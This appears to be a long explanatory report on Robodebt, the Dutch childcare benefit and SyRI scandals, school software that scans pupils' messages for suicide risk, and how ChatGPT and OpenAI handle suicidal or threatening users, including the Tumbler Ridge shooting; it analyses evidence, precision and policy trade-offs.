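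Robodebt used data matching, applying a fixed rule to two linked databases without machine learning. The annual income totals were mostly correct, but the scheme wrongly inferred fortnightly income by averaging them. Employers have since started reporting each pay run to the tax office. This closer monitoring would have prevented the error, but so would asking employers for payslips. Some claimants had under-reported their earnings, and averaging could not distinguish them from the others. The government eventually reduced every averaged debt to zero, so the share of those debts that were genuine remains unknown.

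### Having to prove that you owe nothing

Officials are supposed to have evidence of a debt before they demand payment, but Robodebt reversed this burden of proof. The department treated a difference between two databases as a debt unless the person could disprove it, usually with payslips or bank statements from years earlier, by which time the employer might have closed. In 2016, Parliament also abolished a six-year limit on recovering such debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat welfare recipients differently from other debtors.

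Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, an article on the commission's report, reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. A Senate committee's 2022 report, *Accountability and justice*, counts only the debts it calls illegitimate, an estimated $1.73 billion raised against about 433,000 people. That averages about $4,000 each, or 15 weeks of the benefit in the example. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. People took out loans, used credit cards or drained their retirement savings to pay.

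Those who challenged a debt often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the tribunal that reviewed government decisions rejected income averaging in numerous cases. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal, so each win helped only the person who had brought the case. In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, shortly before the Federal Court declared one woman's averaged debt invalid.

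### What the Royal Commission found about suicide

The commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined 115 witnesses and more than 10,000 exhibits. It heard evidence that the scheme had been a factor in at least three suicides, and it was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". Two of the witnesses were mothers whose sons had died. RNZ (2023) describes the three deaths as a result of the policy, while Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* calls the scheme a factor in them, which fits the evidence better. Suicide Prevention Australia, an umbrella body for prevention groups, attributes "immense distress and hardship" to the scheme in its *Media statement Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* and concludes that this made existing risk factors for suicide worse.

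The finding is the best evidence in any of the cases so far that a system of linked records contributed to deaths, but it concerns only a few people whose families or records came to the commission's attention. Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, could not provide figures. In 2019 officials had told the Senate that 2,030 people had died, from any cause, after receiving one of the scheme's first letters between July 2016 and October 2018. Some people in any large group die over two years, and many welfare recipients are ill, so without a comparison group the number is not evidence that the letters caused any deaths.

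Because the department sent its letters in batches, researchers could run a better test by comparing deaths and hospital admissions among people who received them early with those among similar people due to receive them later.

Officials had signs of distress long before the inquiry. In January 2017, Centrelink's Twitter account was directing upset claimants to Lifeline, a crisis telephone service. According to Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, the commission found that individual deaths may have led to internal reviews of those cases, but never to a systemic review of the scheme. Centrelink also marked the files of people it considered vulnerable. The commission recommended that this marker no longer expire automatically and that staff contact the person before removing it.

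The commission collected testimony and documents but did not ask a sample of debtors whether they had wished to be dead, as the first question of the Columbia scale does, so this evidence does not show how many had. It did conclude that the scheme made many people feel like criminals and "traumatised" them "on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

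The reversed burden of proof could plausibly cause despair by itself. People who really owe money can find out how much and try to arrange repayment, but someone who has to disprove a debt may need records that no longer exist, while the agency treats a failure to reply as an admission. The independent MP Andrew Wilkie (2026) describes pensioners, students and jobseekers who spent years trying to prove that they owed nothing. Like the East Germans who could not see why the Stasi had chosen them, they faced an accusation without any reason they could answer.

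The demand for money could also explain much of the distress. A 2013 meta-analysis by Thomas Richardson and colleagues found that people with unsecured debts had about three times the odds of a mental disorder, though debt and illness can each cause the other. Robodebt's targets, often on very low incomes, faced both a debt and the task of disproving it, and the testimony doesn't show how much each pressure contributed. Comparing claimants who still had their old payslips with those who had lost them would help separate these effects, since all of them received a demand but only some could answer it.

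### A trained model in the Netherlands

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards the cost of registered childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks the claim later. In 2013, politicians demanded tougher checks after news reports that organised gangs had used false addresses to claim Dutch allowances. That year the authority began using what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model, which scored childcare applications by their risk of inaccuracy.

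Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system used machine learning. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, so it could learn whom they tended to suspect, as in the customs example. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), and Amnesty found that applicants without it received higher scores.

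A Politico article reproduced by the AI Incident Database reports that dual nationality was a big risk indicator, as was a low income. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020, however, that the model recorded only whether a person was Dutch, so a parent with Dutch and Moroccan passports would have counted as Dutch. The tax authority had also unnecessarily kept the second nationalities of 1.4 million Dutch citizens on file and used nationality in searches for organised fraud. The regulator found all three practices unlawful, and the use of nationality in the model and the searches discriminatory as well. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of more than 270,000 people whom officials had linked with possible fraud.

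Amnesty found that officials who reviewed flagged applications received no explanation for the high scores. The authority stopped parents' payments and demanded documents, often without saying what was wrong with the ones they had already sent. When some parents later asked for their files, officials sent pages with nearly every line blacked out.

The authority then reclaimed whole allowances over small faults. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the allowance covers €10,000, and the parents can prove that they paid only €1,500 of their own €2,000 share. The authority held that the parents had lost their right to the allowance and demanded all €10,000, when a proportionate response would have been to reclaim something for the missing €500. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. If officials decided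 that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they refused the parent an affordable repayment plan.

A parliamentary committee published its report on the affair, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It concluded that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in its 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), that the same thing could happen again.

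### What happened to the families

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and people from ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected. Debts led to evictions, unemployment and illness. The compensation scheme pays parents €500 for mental suffering for every half-year their case lasted. Press accounts mention suicides in passing, with too little information to link any particular death to the affair.

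The affair's effects on child protection are hard to separate from the troubles that some families already had. Courts placed about 2,000 children of recognised victims in care between 2015 and 2022. Statistics Netherlands compared the victims with similar families who had not been caught up in the affair and found that being a victim had not increased the chance of a child protection measure, although many people had concluded that the tax authority's demands had broken up these families. Many of the affected families had been poor or in difficulty beforehand. The finding is an average, so the debts may still have led to children being taken into care in some families.

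Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that on 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. The children had brought the claim themselves.

### The ruling against SyRI

Dutch judges had already set a legal limit on a different system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), which let public agencies link their records about an area's residents, including work, tax, benefits, housing and debt records. The software replaced names with codes, compared the linked records with a risk model, and restored the identities of people who matched so that officials could investigate them. DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reports that four local authorities had used SyRI to list people suspected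 of fraud. The government did not tell people they were on a list.

On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. They objected that the government had disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators it used, so residents could not defend themselves and the court could not check whether the system was fair. Nor could the court verify the government's claim that SyRI did not teach itself anything. The judges also saw a risk of discrimination, since the agencies had aimed SyRI at what Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* calls "so-called problem neighbourhoods".

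The claimants won because the government could not show that SyRI's interference with everybody's private life was fair. They did not have to prove that SyRI had falsely accused anyone. In practice, this put the burden of proof back on the state. Robodebt's victims managed this only later, because they had to wait until they had received a demand.

The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But the judgment covered only the SyRI legislation. The tax authority ran its childcare model separately, and the judges did not forbid risk scoring itself. In 2024 parliament passed a law that allows some public bodies to pool data in partnerships, mainly to fight organised crime. Critics nicknamed it "Super SyRI".

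### Was the policy to blame, or the data?

Defenders of data-driven checks can argue that software did not cause the worst of this suffering. Even Amnesty International's question-and-answer sheet on its report, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), calls the risk model a small but important part of the affair. Human investigators also targeted whole groups of parents for using the same childcare agency, and officials and judges decided that a missing €500 should cost €10,000. In Australia, staff had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before Robodebt, and people chose to hire the debt collectors.

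It helps to separate the number of people harmed from how badly each is harmed:

total harm ≈ people accused × share of them harmed × average harm to each of those people.

Policy largely determines how much harm a flag does, since a correct flag can still ruin a family if the penalty is disproportionate. In the Dutch case, even a perfectly accurate model would have harmed parents who had made small mistakes, so a fairer repayment rule would have helped them more than a better model.

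The data system has most influence over the first two terms. The Australian government went from 20,000 checks a year to 20,000 a week, about 52 times as many, which it could not have done with staff looking into each case. The Dutch model also influenced who was checked, and nationality was one of its inputs. In Australia the policy and the software were hard to separate, because checks on this scale were cheap only if nobody asked employers for payslips. A government that had to pay for proper checks would probably have chosen a much smaller scheme.

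The objection is therefore right about how severely people suffered, but it is a poor defence of the systems. It also helps identify two kinds of remedy. Officials can test software for errors and bias, and they can limit what happens after the software flags someone. The Royal Commission recommended both. It proposed that agencies publish their rules and algorithms for expert scrutiny and give people a clear way to seek a review. It also proposed that staff consider each debtor's circumstances and stop collecting while a person disputes a debt, unless a law expressly allows them to continue.

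### Compensation, prosecutions and reform by late 2026

In 2020, the Australian government agreed to refund money it had collected on averaged debts and to pay a further $112 million to settle a class action. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), a Federal Court judge approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, under which about 125,000 people will share $475 million, an average of $3,800 each. The lawyers had reopened the case because the first settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. According to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the government planned to pay the money before the end of 2026 and to exempt it from tax and the benefit income test.

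No official has faced prosecution. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate but reversed that decision after criticism from its own inspector. In March 2026 it found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* explains that one intentionally misled another department in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and that the other intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either for prosecution because important admissions they had made to its investigators would not be admissible in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that the NACC cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister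 in 2015.

The government accepted, at least in principle, all of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations except one that would have ended the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. It has replaced the old tribunal and brought back an advisory council on administrative decisions. The anti-corruption commission thinks the changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the ombudsman are enough to prevent the same misconduct. Those changes would make it harder to hide that a scheme is illegal, but they do not test whether its calculations are sound. To address that, the Royal Commission wanted a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them.

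Dutch redress has been slower and has involved errors of its own. Since late 2020, recognised victims have received at least €30,000 after a fairly light check intended to spare them another long wait. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, that this delayed help for the real victims, and that the ministry will not reclaim the money. If NRC's sources are right, the count of more than 40,000 recognised victims is a poor measure of how many people the affair harmed.

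*Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a government progress letter from September, reports that officials have finished nearly all the full assessments. The remaining work is mainly compensation for further losses. A foundation that handles many of these claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Sandra Palmen, the minister who set up a task force to speed this up, was a legal adviser at the tax authority in 2017. That year she wrote a memo concluding that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents, but her superiors did not follow it. In October 2026, her government sent parliament a bill that would set clearer steps and deadlines for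 the support parents receive, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

Dutch prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because the state is immune from prosecution for such acts. Since then the government has opened a public register of algorithms, and the data protection authority has begun coordinating their supervision. Amnesty wants a stronger measure, a binding ban on officials using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them to score people for fraud, as Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva write in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*.

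Removing nationality alone would not be enough. The Dutch agency that pays student grants chose students for home visits by their age, type of education and distance from their parents' address. None of these criteria mentions origin, but the agency checked students with a migration background far more often than others. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that public agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia still use AI to look for benefit fraud. According to local campaigners and a 2023 journalistic investigation, the algorithms appear to flag certain groups disproportionately.

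## School and chatbot systems that scan messages for signs of suicide

Thousands of American school districts use monitoring software to search for children who might hurt themselves. Unlike the Australian and Dutch welfare systems, which searched for people who might owe money, this software is meant to protect the people it monitors. Researchers from RAND, an American research institute, wrote in TIME that suicide is the second leading cause of death among Americans aged 10 to 14, and that schools are short of psychologists and counsellors. A child who wants to die may type this into a search engine without telling any adult. If software can find some of these children in time, surveillance would relieve the kind of despair that its critics fear it causes.

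### How the school products work

*‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes Gaggle, a product that about 1,500 school districts use to monitor some six million pupils. A machine-learning model scans what pupils write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and what they do on their own devices while logged in to a school account. When it detects a possible sign of self-harm, suicide, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's human reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem may be serious and phone a school official if the danger seems imminent. In the rare cases when nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the child.

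The school decides how to respond to an alert. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told the reporters that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases.

GoGuardian, a Los Angeles company, began with filters that blocked pornography for pupils. According to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018), it moved into suicide prevention after a pupil died at a school testing its software and an administrator asked whether better monitoring could have helped. Its first system matched keywords and produced thousands of needless alerts, so the company added machine learning. Its current product, Beacon, grades alerts by urgency, and since summer 2025 it has also scanned what pupils type into chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lightspeed Alert, a rival product, can be very fast. A 16-year-old in West Palm Beach, Florida, learned that two pupils at her school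 had typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. Staff took them away about five minutes later.

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies. Twelve offered monitoring around the clock wherever the pupil was, and four gave individual pupils a "wellness" or "risk" score. Six, including GoGuardian and Lightspeed, advertised human reviewers. That count may be too low, because the paper lists Gaggle among the companies without them, while the AP reported that Gaggle has them and Lawrence Public Schools, a Kansas district that used Gaggle, described them to parents. Marketing pages are also a poor guide to what companies do. O'Daffer and colleagues point out that the software watches poorer pupils most closely, because many of them have no computer except the school's.

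The RAND researchers found that many schools automatically send alerts about suicide risk to the local police at weekends and during holidays, when no staff are available to read them.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a district has 10,000 pupils, 20 of them at risk of suicide. Its software flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other pupils.

| | In danger | Not in danger | All pupils |
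|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| All pupils | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Of the 517 alerts, 18 concern a child in danger, a precision of about 3.5%. For at least half of the alerts to be correct, the software could wrongly flag no more than 18 of the 9,980 other pupils, or 0.18%.

Human reviewers can help. If they discarded nine in ten false alerts and mistakenly discarded one in ten true ones, the school would receive about 66 alerts, 16 of them correct (a precision of about 25%). But the system would then miss about four of the 20 children instead of two.

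Precision also depends on what counts as danger. In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 20% of high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. If the district wanted to find all such students, it would have about 2,000 to find. Software with the same error rates would flag 1,800 of them and 400 others, a precision of 82%. A vendor who says most alerts are right and a critic who says almost all are wrong can therefore both be correct about the same software. An alert is fairly good evidence that a child is unhappy but very weak evidence that the child is about to attempt suicide.

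School districts have released only a few figures, and they measure different things.

| District | Period | Alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 pupils flagged | About 10% of all pupils, and 1 in 4 at an arts school |
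| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 led to involuntary hospitalisation |

The Lawrence figures come closest to a measure of precision. Lurye (2025) obtained them through a public records request for *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Homework alone set off more than 200 false alarms. Just over a third of the alerts seemed worth attention, about ten times the share in the worked example, but Gaggle's reviewers had already discarded some of the false ones. The alerts also covered matters such as nudity, and officials could count something as an issue without thinking a child was in danger. The figures do not show how many children the software missed.

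Monitoring software in Vancouver, Washington, flagged about one pupil in ten in a single year. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, safety officers received about 125 alerts a year. Vancouver's children are unlikely to be so much more troubled, so the software's settings, or the kinds of alert that reached the officers, probably explain most of the difference. The high rate at Vancouver's arts school may partly reflect what its pupils write. One of them had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

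Lawrence also shows how little a district may know about the software it uses. In its first weeks, Gaggle sent administrators nearly 190 alerts, many of them outside school hours, and the superintendent admitted that the launch had not gone smoothly, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497* records that when someone asked for audits of Gaggle's accuracy or bias, the district replied that it had none, only a summary of how many alerts it had received. Student journalists and artists sued the district in 2025, arguing that the monitoring was unconstitutional. The Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* reports that the district switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, during the lawsuit. When another local paper requested records about the change, the district asked for nearly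 $13,000, and later nearly $1,500 for a much narrower request, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence Public Schools delays public records for months, wants $13K for fulfillment* (2026).

### Do the alerts save lives?

Many school staff are sure that these systems help pupils at risk. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with school staff and health care providers. Some described alerts about a pupil at imminent risk whom the school would probably not have found otherwise, according to CSBA's *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students*. Officials in Lawrence say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In a district near Seattle, a middle school pupil who may have been trafficked wrote messages on a monitored account because the pupil knew staff would read them.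 The former superintendent called this the pupil's way of asking for help.

These accounts are good evidence that alerts have led adults to children who needed them. They cannot show how many of those children would otherwise have died, because most people who consider suicide do not go on to attempt it. GoGuardian (2025) claimed in a press release that Beacon had prevented physical harm to an estimated 18,623 students, but according to the footnote, that figure is only the number of students the alerts had identified as at risk.

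The best evidence for an effect on deaths is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which compared 65 counties that had used Beacon for a sustained period with 1,236 that had not. It used a difference-in-differences design, which estimates an effect as

(change in rate in Beacon counties) − (change in rate in other counties).

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced all counties equally, such as the pandemic. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after the analysts adjusted for demographic and regional factors.

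The study's design cannot separate Beacon's effect from other causes that affected only the Beacon counties. Places that buy such software may also be more likely to hire counsellors or start other prevention programmes. Suicides are also rare enough that county rates vary widely from year to year. In 2021 about 11 in every 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 24 died by suicide, so a county with 20,000 people of that age would expect only about two deaths a year. The reported effect also looks too large. If schools with Beacon taught half of a county's young people, the software would have had to cut suicides among them by more than half to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. The evaluation includes a warning against drawing causal conclusions. GoGuardian's summary of the results uses the words "we analyzed", which suggests that the company took part in the study.

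GoGuardian also cites the Neosho school district in Missouri. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that the district averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon, and GoGuardian reports none in the four years afterwards. But Neosho introduced other support for pupils at the same time, and a district that buys the software after an unusually bad period would probably see fewer deaths anyway.

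RAND's 2023 review found "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Its researchers add that no study has followed up flagged pupils to see who was at risk, or looked for at-risk pupils whom the software missed. The county study did neither. A district could run a better test by switching the software on in randomly chosen schools first, while offering the same counselling in all of them. Researchers could then compare the two groups of schools on hospital treatment for suicide attempts and on pupils' anonymous answers about whether they wished to be dead.

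Such a trial should also compare the software with what else the money could buy. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as one more counsellor. RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux argues that more alerts will not prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond to them. Help that people seek themselves may also work. Shastri (2026), in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, reports that in the first two and a half years of the 988 crisis line, nearly 4,400 fewer young Americans died by suicide than researchers had projected. That estimate also lacks a randomised comparison, but a hotline does not require monitoring people's messages.

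### What an alert can do to a child

In 2024 and 2025, reporters who requested records about Vancouver's software accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted documents, because the links to the screenshots had no password. At least six pupils had written about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria, so the alerts may have outed them to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023. Gay and transgender young people are more likely than others to have suicidal thoughts and often look for support online, so the software can expose some of the children who most need protection. Gaggle now requires a login to see a screenshot after 72 hours, but leaves the links open until then so that staff can respond quickly from their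 phones at night.

Alerts about violence can harm a child more than alerts about suicide. In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her about her tan, made an offensive joke in a school chat about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and the police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, so the law and the officers were mostly responsible for how harshly she was treated, but without the software no adult might have seen the joke.

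An alert about suicide can also bring in the police or lead to punishment. Polk County's 72 hospitalisations took place under a Florida law that lets the authorities have a person examined against their will. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the civil rights organisation Southern Poverty Law Center, said that a very high proportion of children remember the experience as traumatic. A teacher told RAND's researchers that the school had suspended a pupil with mental health problems instead of sending them to a counsellor. RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024), an interview with one of the researchers, advises parents to ask who receives an alert and whether it goes on the child's record.

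For suicide prevention, the most important harm of monitoring may be that it deters pupils from looking for help. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop when she learned about Gaggle, even for information about her periods. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. The same chilling effect followed the Snowden revelations. The Vancouver counsellor called the software good at catching self-harm but said that pupils find workarounds once they know about it. If suicidal pupils also avoid personal searches or find workarounds, the software will miss them, and they may lose a place where they could have found help. Nobody has measured how many do.

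Keeping the monitoring secret is a bad solution, even though it might make the software more effective. In Durham, a teacher who did not know about the monitoring promised a pupil confidentiality for an assignment on mental health, and Gaggle then alerted officials to what the pupil had written. Finding out this way is likely to damage trust in the school more than an announcement would have. Pupils who know about the monitoring can also use it deliberately, as the pupil near Seattle did.

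Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, accepts some of the criticism. He said the Tennessee case should have been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". He also argues that leaving children unmonitored online is like sending them to a playground without fences, and that pupils should not expect free expression on a school's computers. Lightspeed says its software lets understaffed schools act early instead of punishing children. Many parents partly agree with the vendors. Dacia Foster, whose daughter wrote the short story in Vancouver, was unhappy about the leaked files but said she would also like to avoid a school shooting or a suicide. Tim Reiland asked whether his daughter Zoe could use her own laptop at school, and the district refused.

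Both sides are weighing false alerts against missed children. Let *p* be the precision of an alert, *B* the benefit of responding to a child in danger and *C* the cost of responding to a child who is not. Responding does more good than harm on average when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose, for illustration, that helping a child in danger is worth 100 units. If a quiet talk with a counsellor harms a child who is not in danger by one unit, the talk is worthwhile at any precision above about 1%. If a police visit does ten units of harm, it is worthwhile only above about 9%. At the 3.5% in the worked example, the school should send the counsellor but not the police. Supporters of monitoring are right that low precision alone is not enough reason to reject the software. But the calculation assumes that the response helps, which researchers have not established, and it leaves out pupils like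 Zoe Reiland, who never set off an alert.

A chatbot can check with a pupil before it alerts anyone. Alongside, a wellness chatbot for schools, screens everything a pupil types for signs of risk, according to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*. If it finds any, it asks the pupil whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil says no, a clinician reviews the conversation within 24 hours. If the pupil confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks standard questions about its severity, such as those on the Columbia scale, directs the pupil to a crisis line and helps to write a safety plan, while the system alerts school staff. A frightened pupil can lie, but asking has little downside and lets the pupil know that an adult may find out.

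### Suicidal conversations with general chatbots

General chatbots such as ChatGPT receive far more of these messages than any school product. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is around 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them make a large difference to the estimate. The estimate is based on signs in the text, not clinical assessments, so it does not show how many of these people were in immediate danger.

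OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise messages that show signs of suicide risk, respond with care and direct the user to a crisis line. In August 2025 the company said that when a user seems to be planning to hurt others, it sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who may ban the account and may inform the police if the threat is imminent. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private.

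OpenAI made an exception for teenagers the following month. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress. Sam Altman, the head of the company, wrote that if a user under 18 was thinking about suicide, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

These changes came soon after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that its software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If the parents' account of the flags is right, the company had the information but lacked a procedure for acting on it.

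### The user OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A case of violence against others has since dominated the debate over when companies should go to the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two relatives at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school. The shooter then died by suicide. DW reports that OpenAI had identified the shooter's ChatGPT account through its abuse detection and banned it in June 2025, without telling the Canadian police.

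About a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed whether to alert the authorities about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026), but the company decided against it. OpenAI judged that the account did not meet its standard of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by SeekYourSounds. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). The provincial government says OpenAI representatives attended a planned meeting with its officials the day after the shooting and did not mention the account.

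The ban had not kept the shooter off ChatGPT. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company found the second account only after the police had released the shooter's name. Closing an account may therefore protect a company's service without protecting anyone else, and it can leave the company unable to monitor a user it is worried about.

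Later that month OpenAI said that it had changed its policy and would have sent the messages to the police under the new rules, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). This shows that OpenAI chose the old threshold, but not that the police would have prevented the shooting, since officers would still have needed grounds to act and would have had to keep acting for months.

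Altman apologised to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". In September the province sued OpenAI in California for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said the company had refused to give her government the chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). By the end of October OpenAI was also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (paNOW, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Until a court or regulator can examine the messages, outsiders must rely on the company's judgement that the threat was not imminent.

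### Should companies have to report?

Eby wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user. Sharma has asked the federal government to change Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

Supporters of a legal duty to report threats can point out that a company may be the only one to know of a threat, and that its employees should not have to decide in private whether to tell a town about it. A company also has a commercial reason to stay silent, because reporting customers may drive them away. Therapists in California have had a comparable duty since 1976, when the state's highest court held in *Tarasoff* that they must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer at an AI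 company may have only a few messages, which could be a threat, a joke or part of a novel.

OpenAI's main argument against reporting more people is that a police visit can itself be distressing, and the argument is stronger at OpenAI's scale. If the company sent the police to only one in 100 of the 1.2 million people whose conversations each week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, there would be 12,000 visits a week, many of them to people in no immediate danger. People who expected a visit might stop telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and might not tell anyone else.

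The same problem affects threats to others, but it is harder to see after a shooting, when everyone knows which banned account belonged to the killer. To judge the threshold, a legislator would also need to know how many other people had written similar messages and harmed nobody. Still, the case for reporting threats to others is stronger than the case for reporting suicidal thoughts. The possible victims do not know they are in danger and cannot protect themselves, whereas a company can offer help to a suicidal user directly in the conversation.

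The first American laws on chatbots and suicide require referrals to crisis services but not reports to the police. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user, to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. A similar California law took effect in January 2026. From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, though not whether the person got help.

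## Monitoring of workers by software

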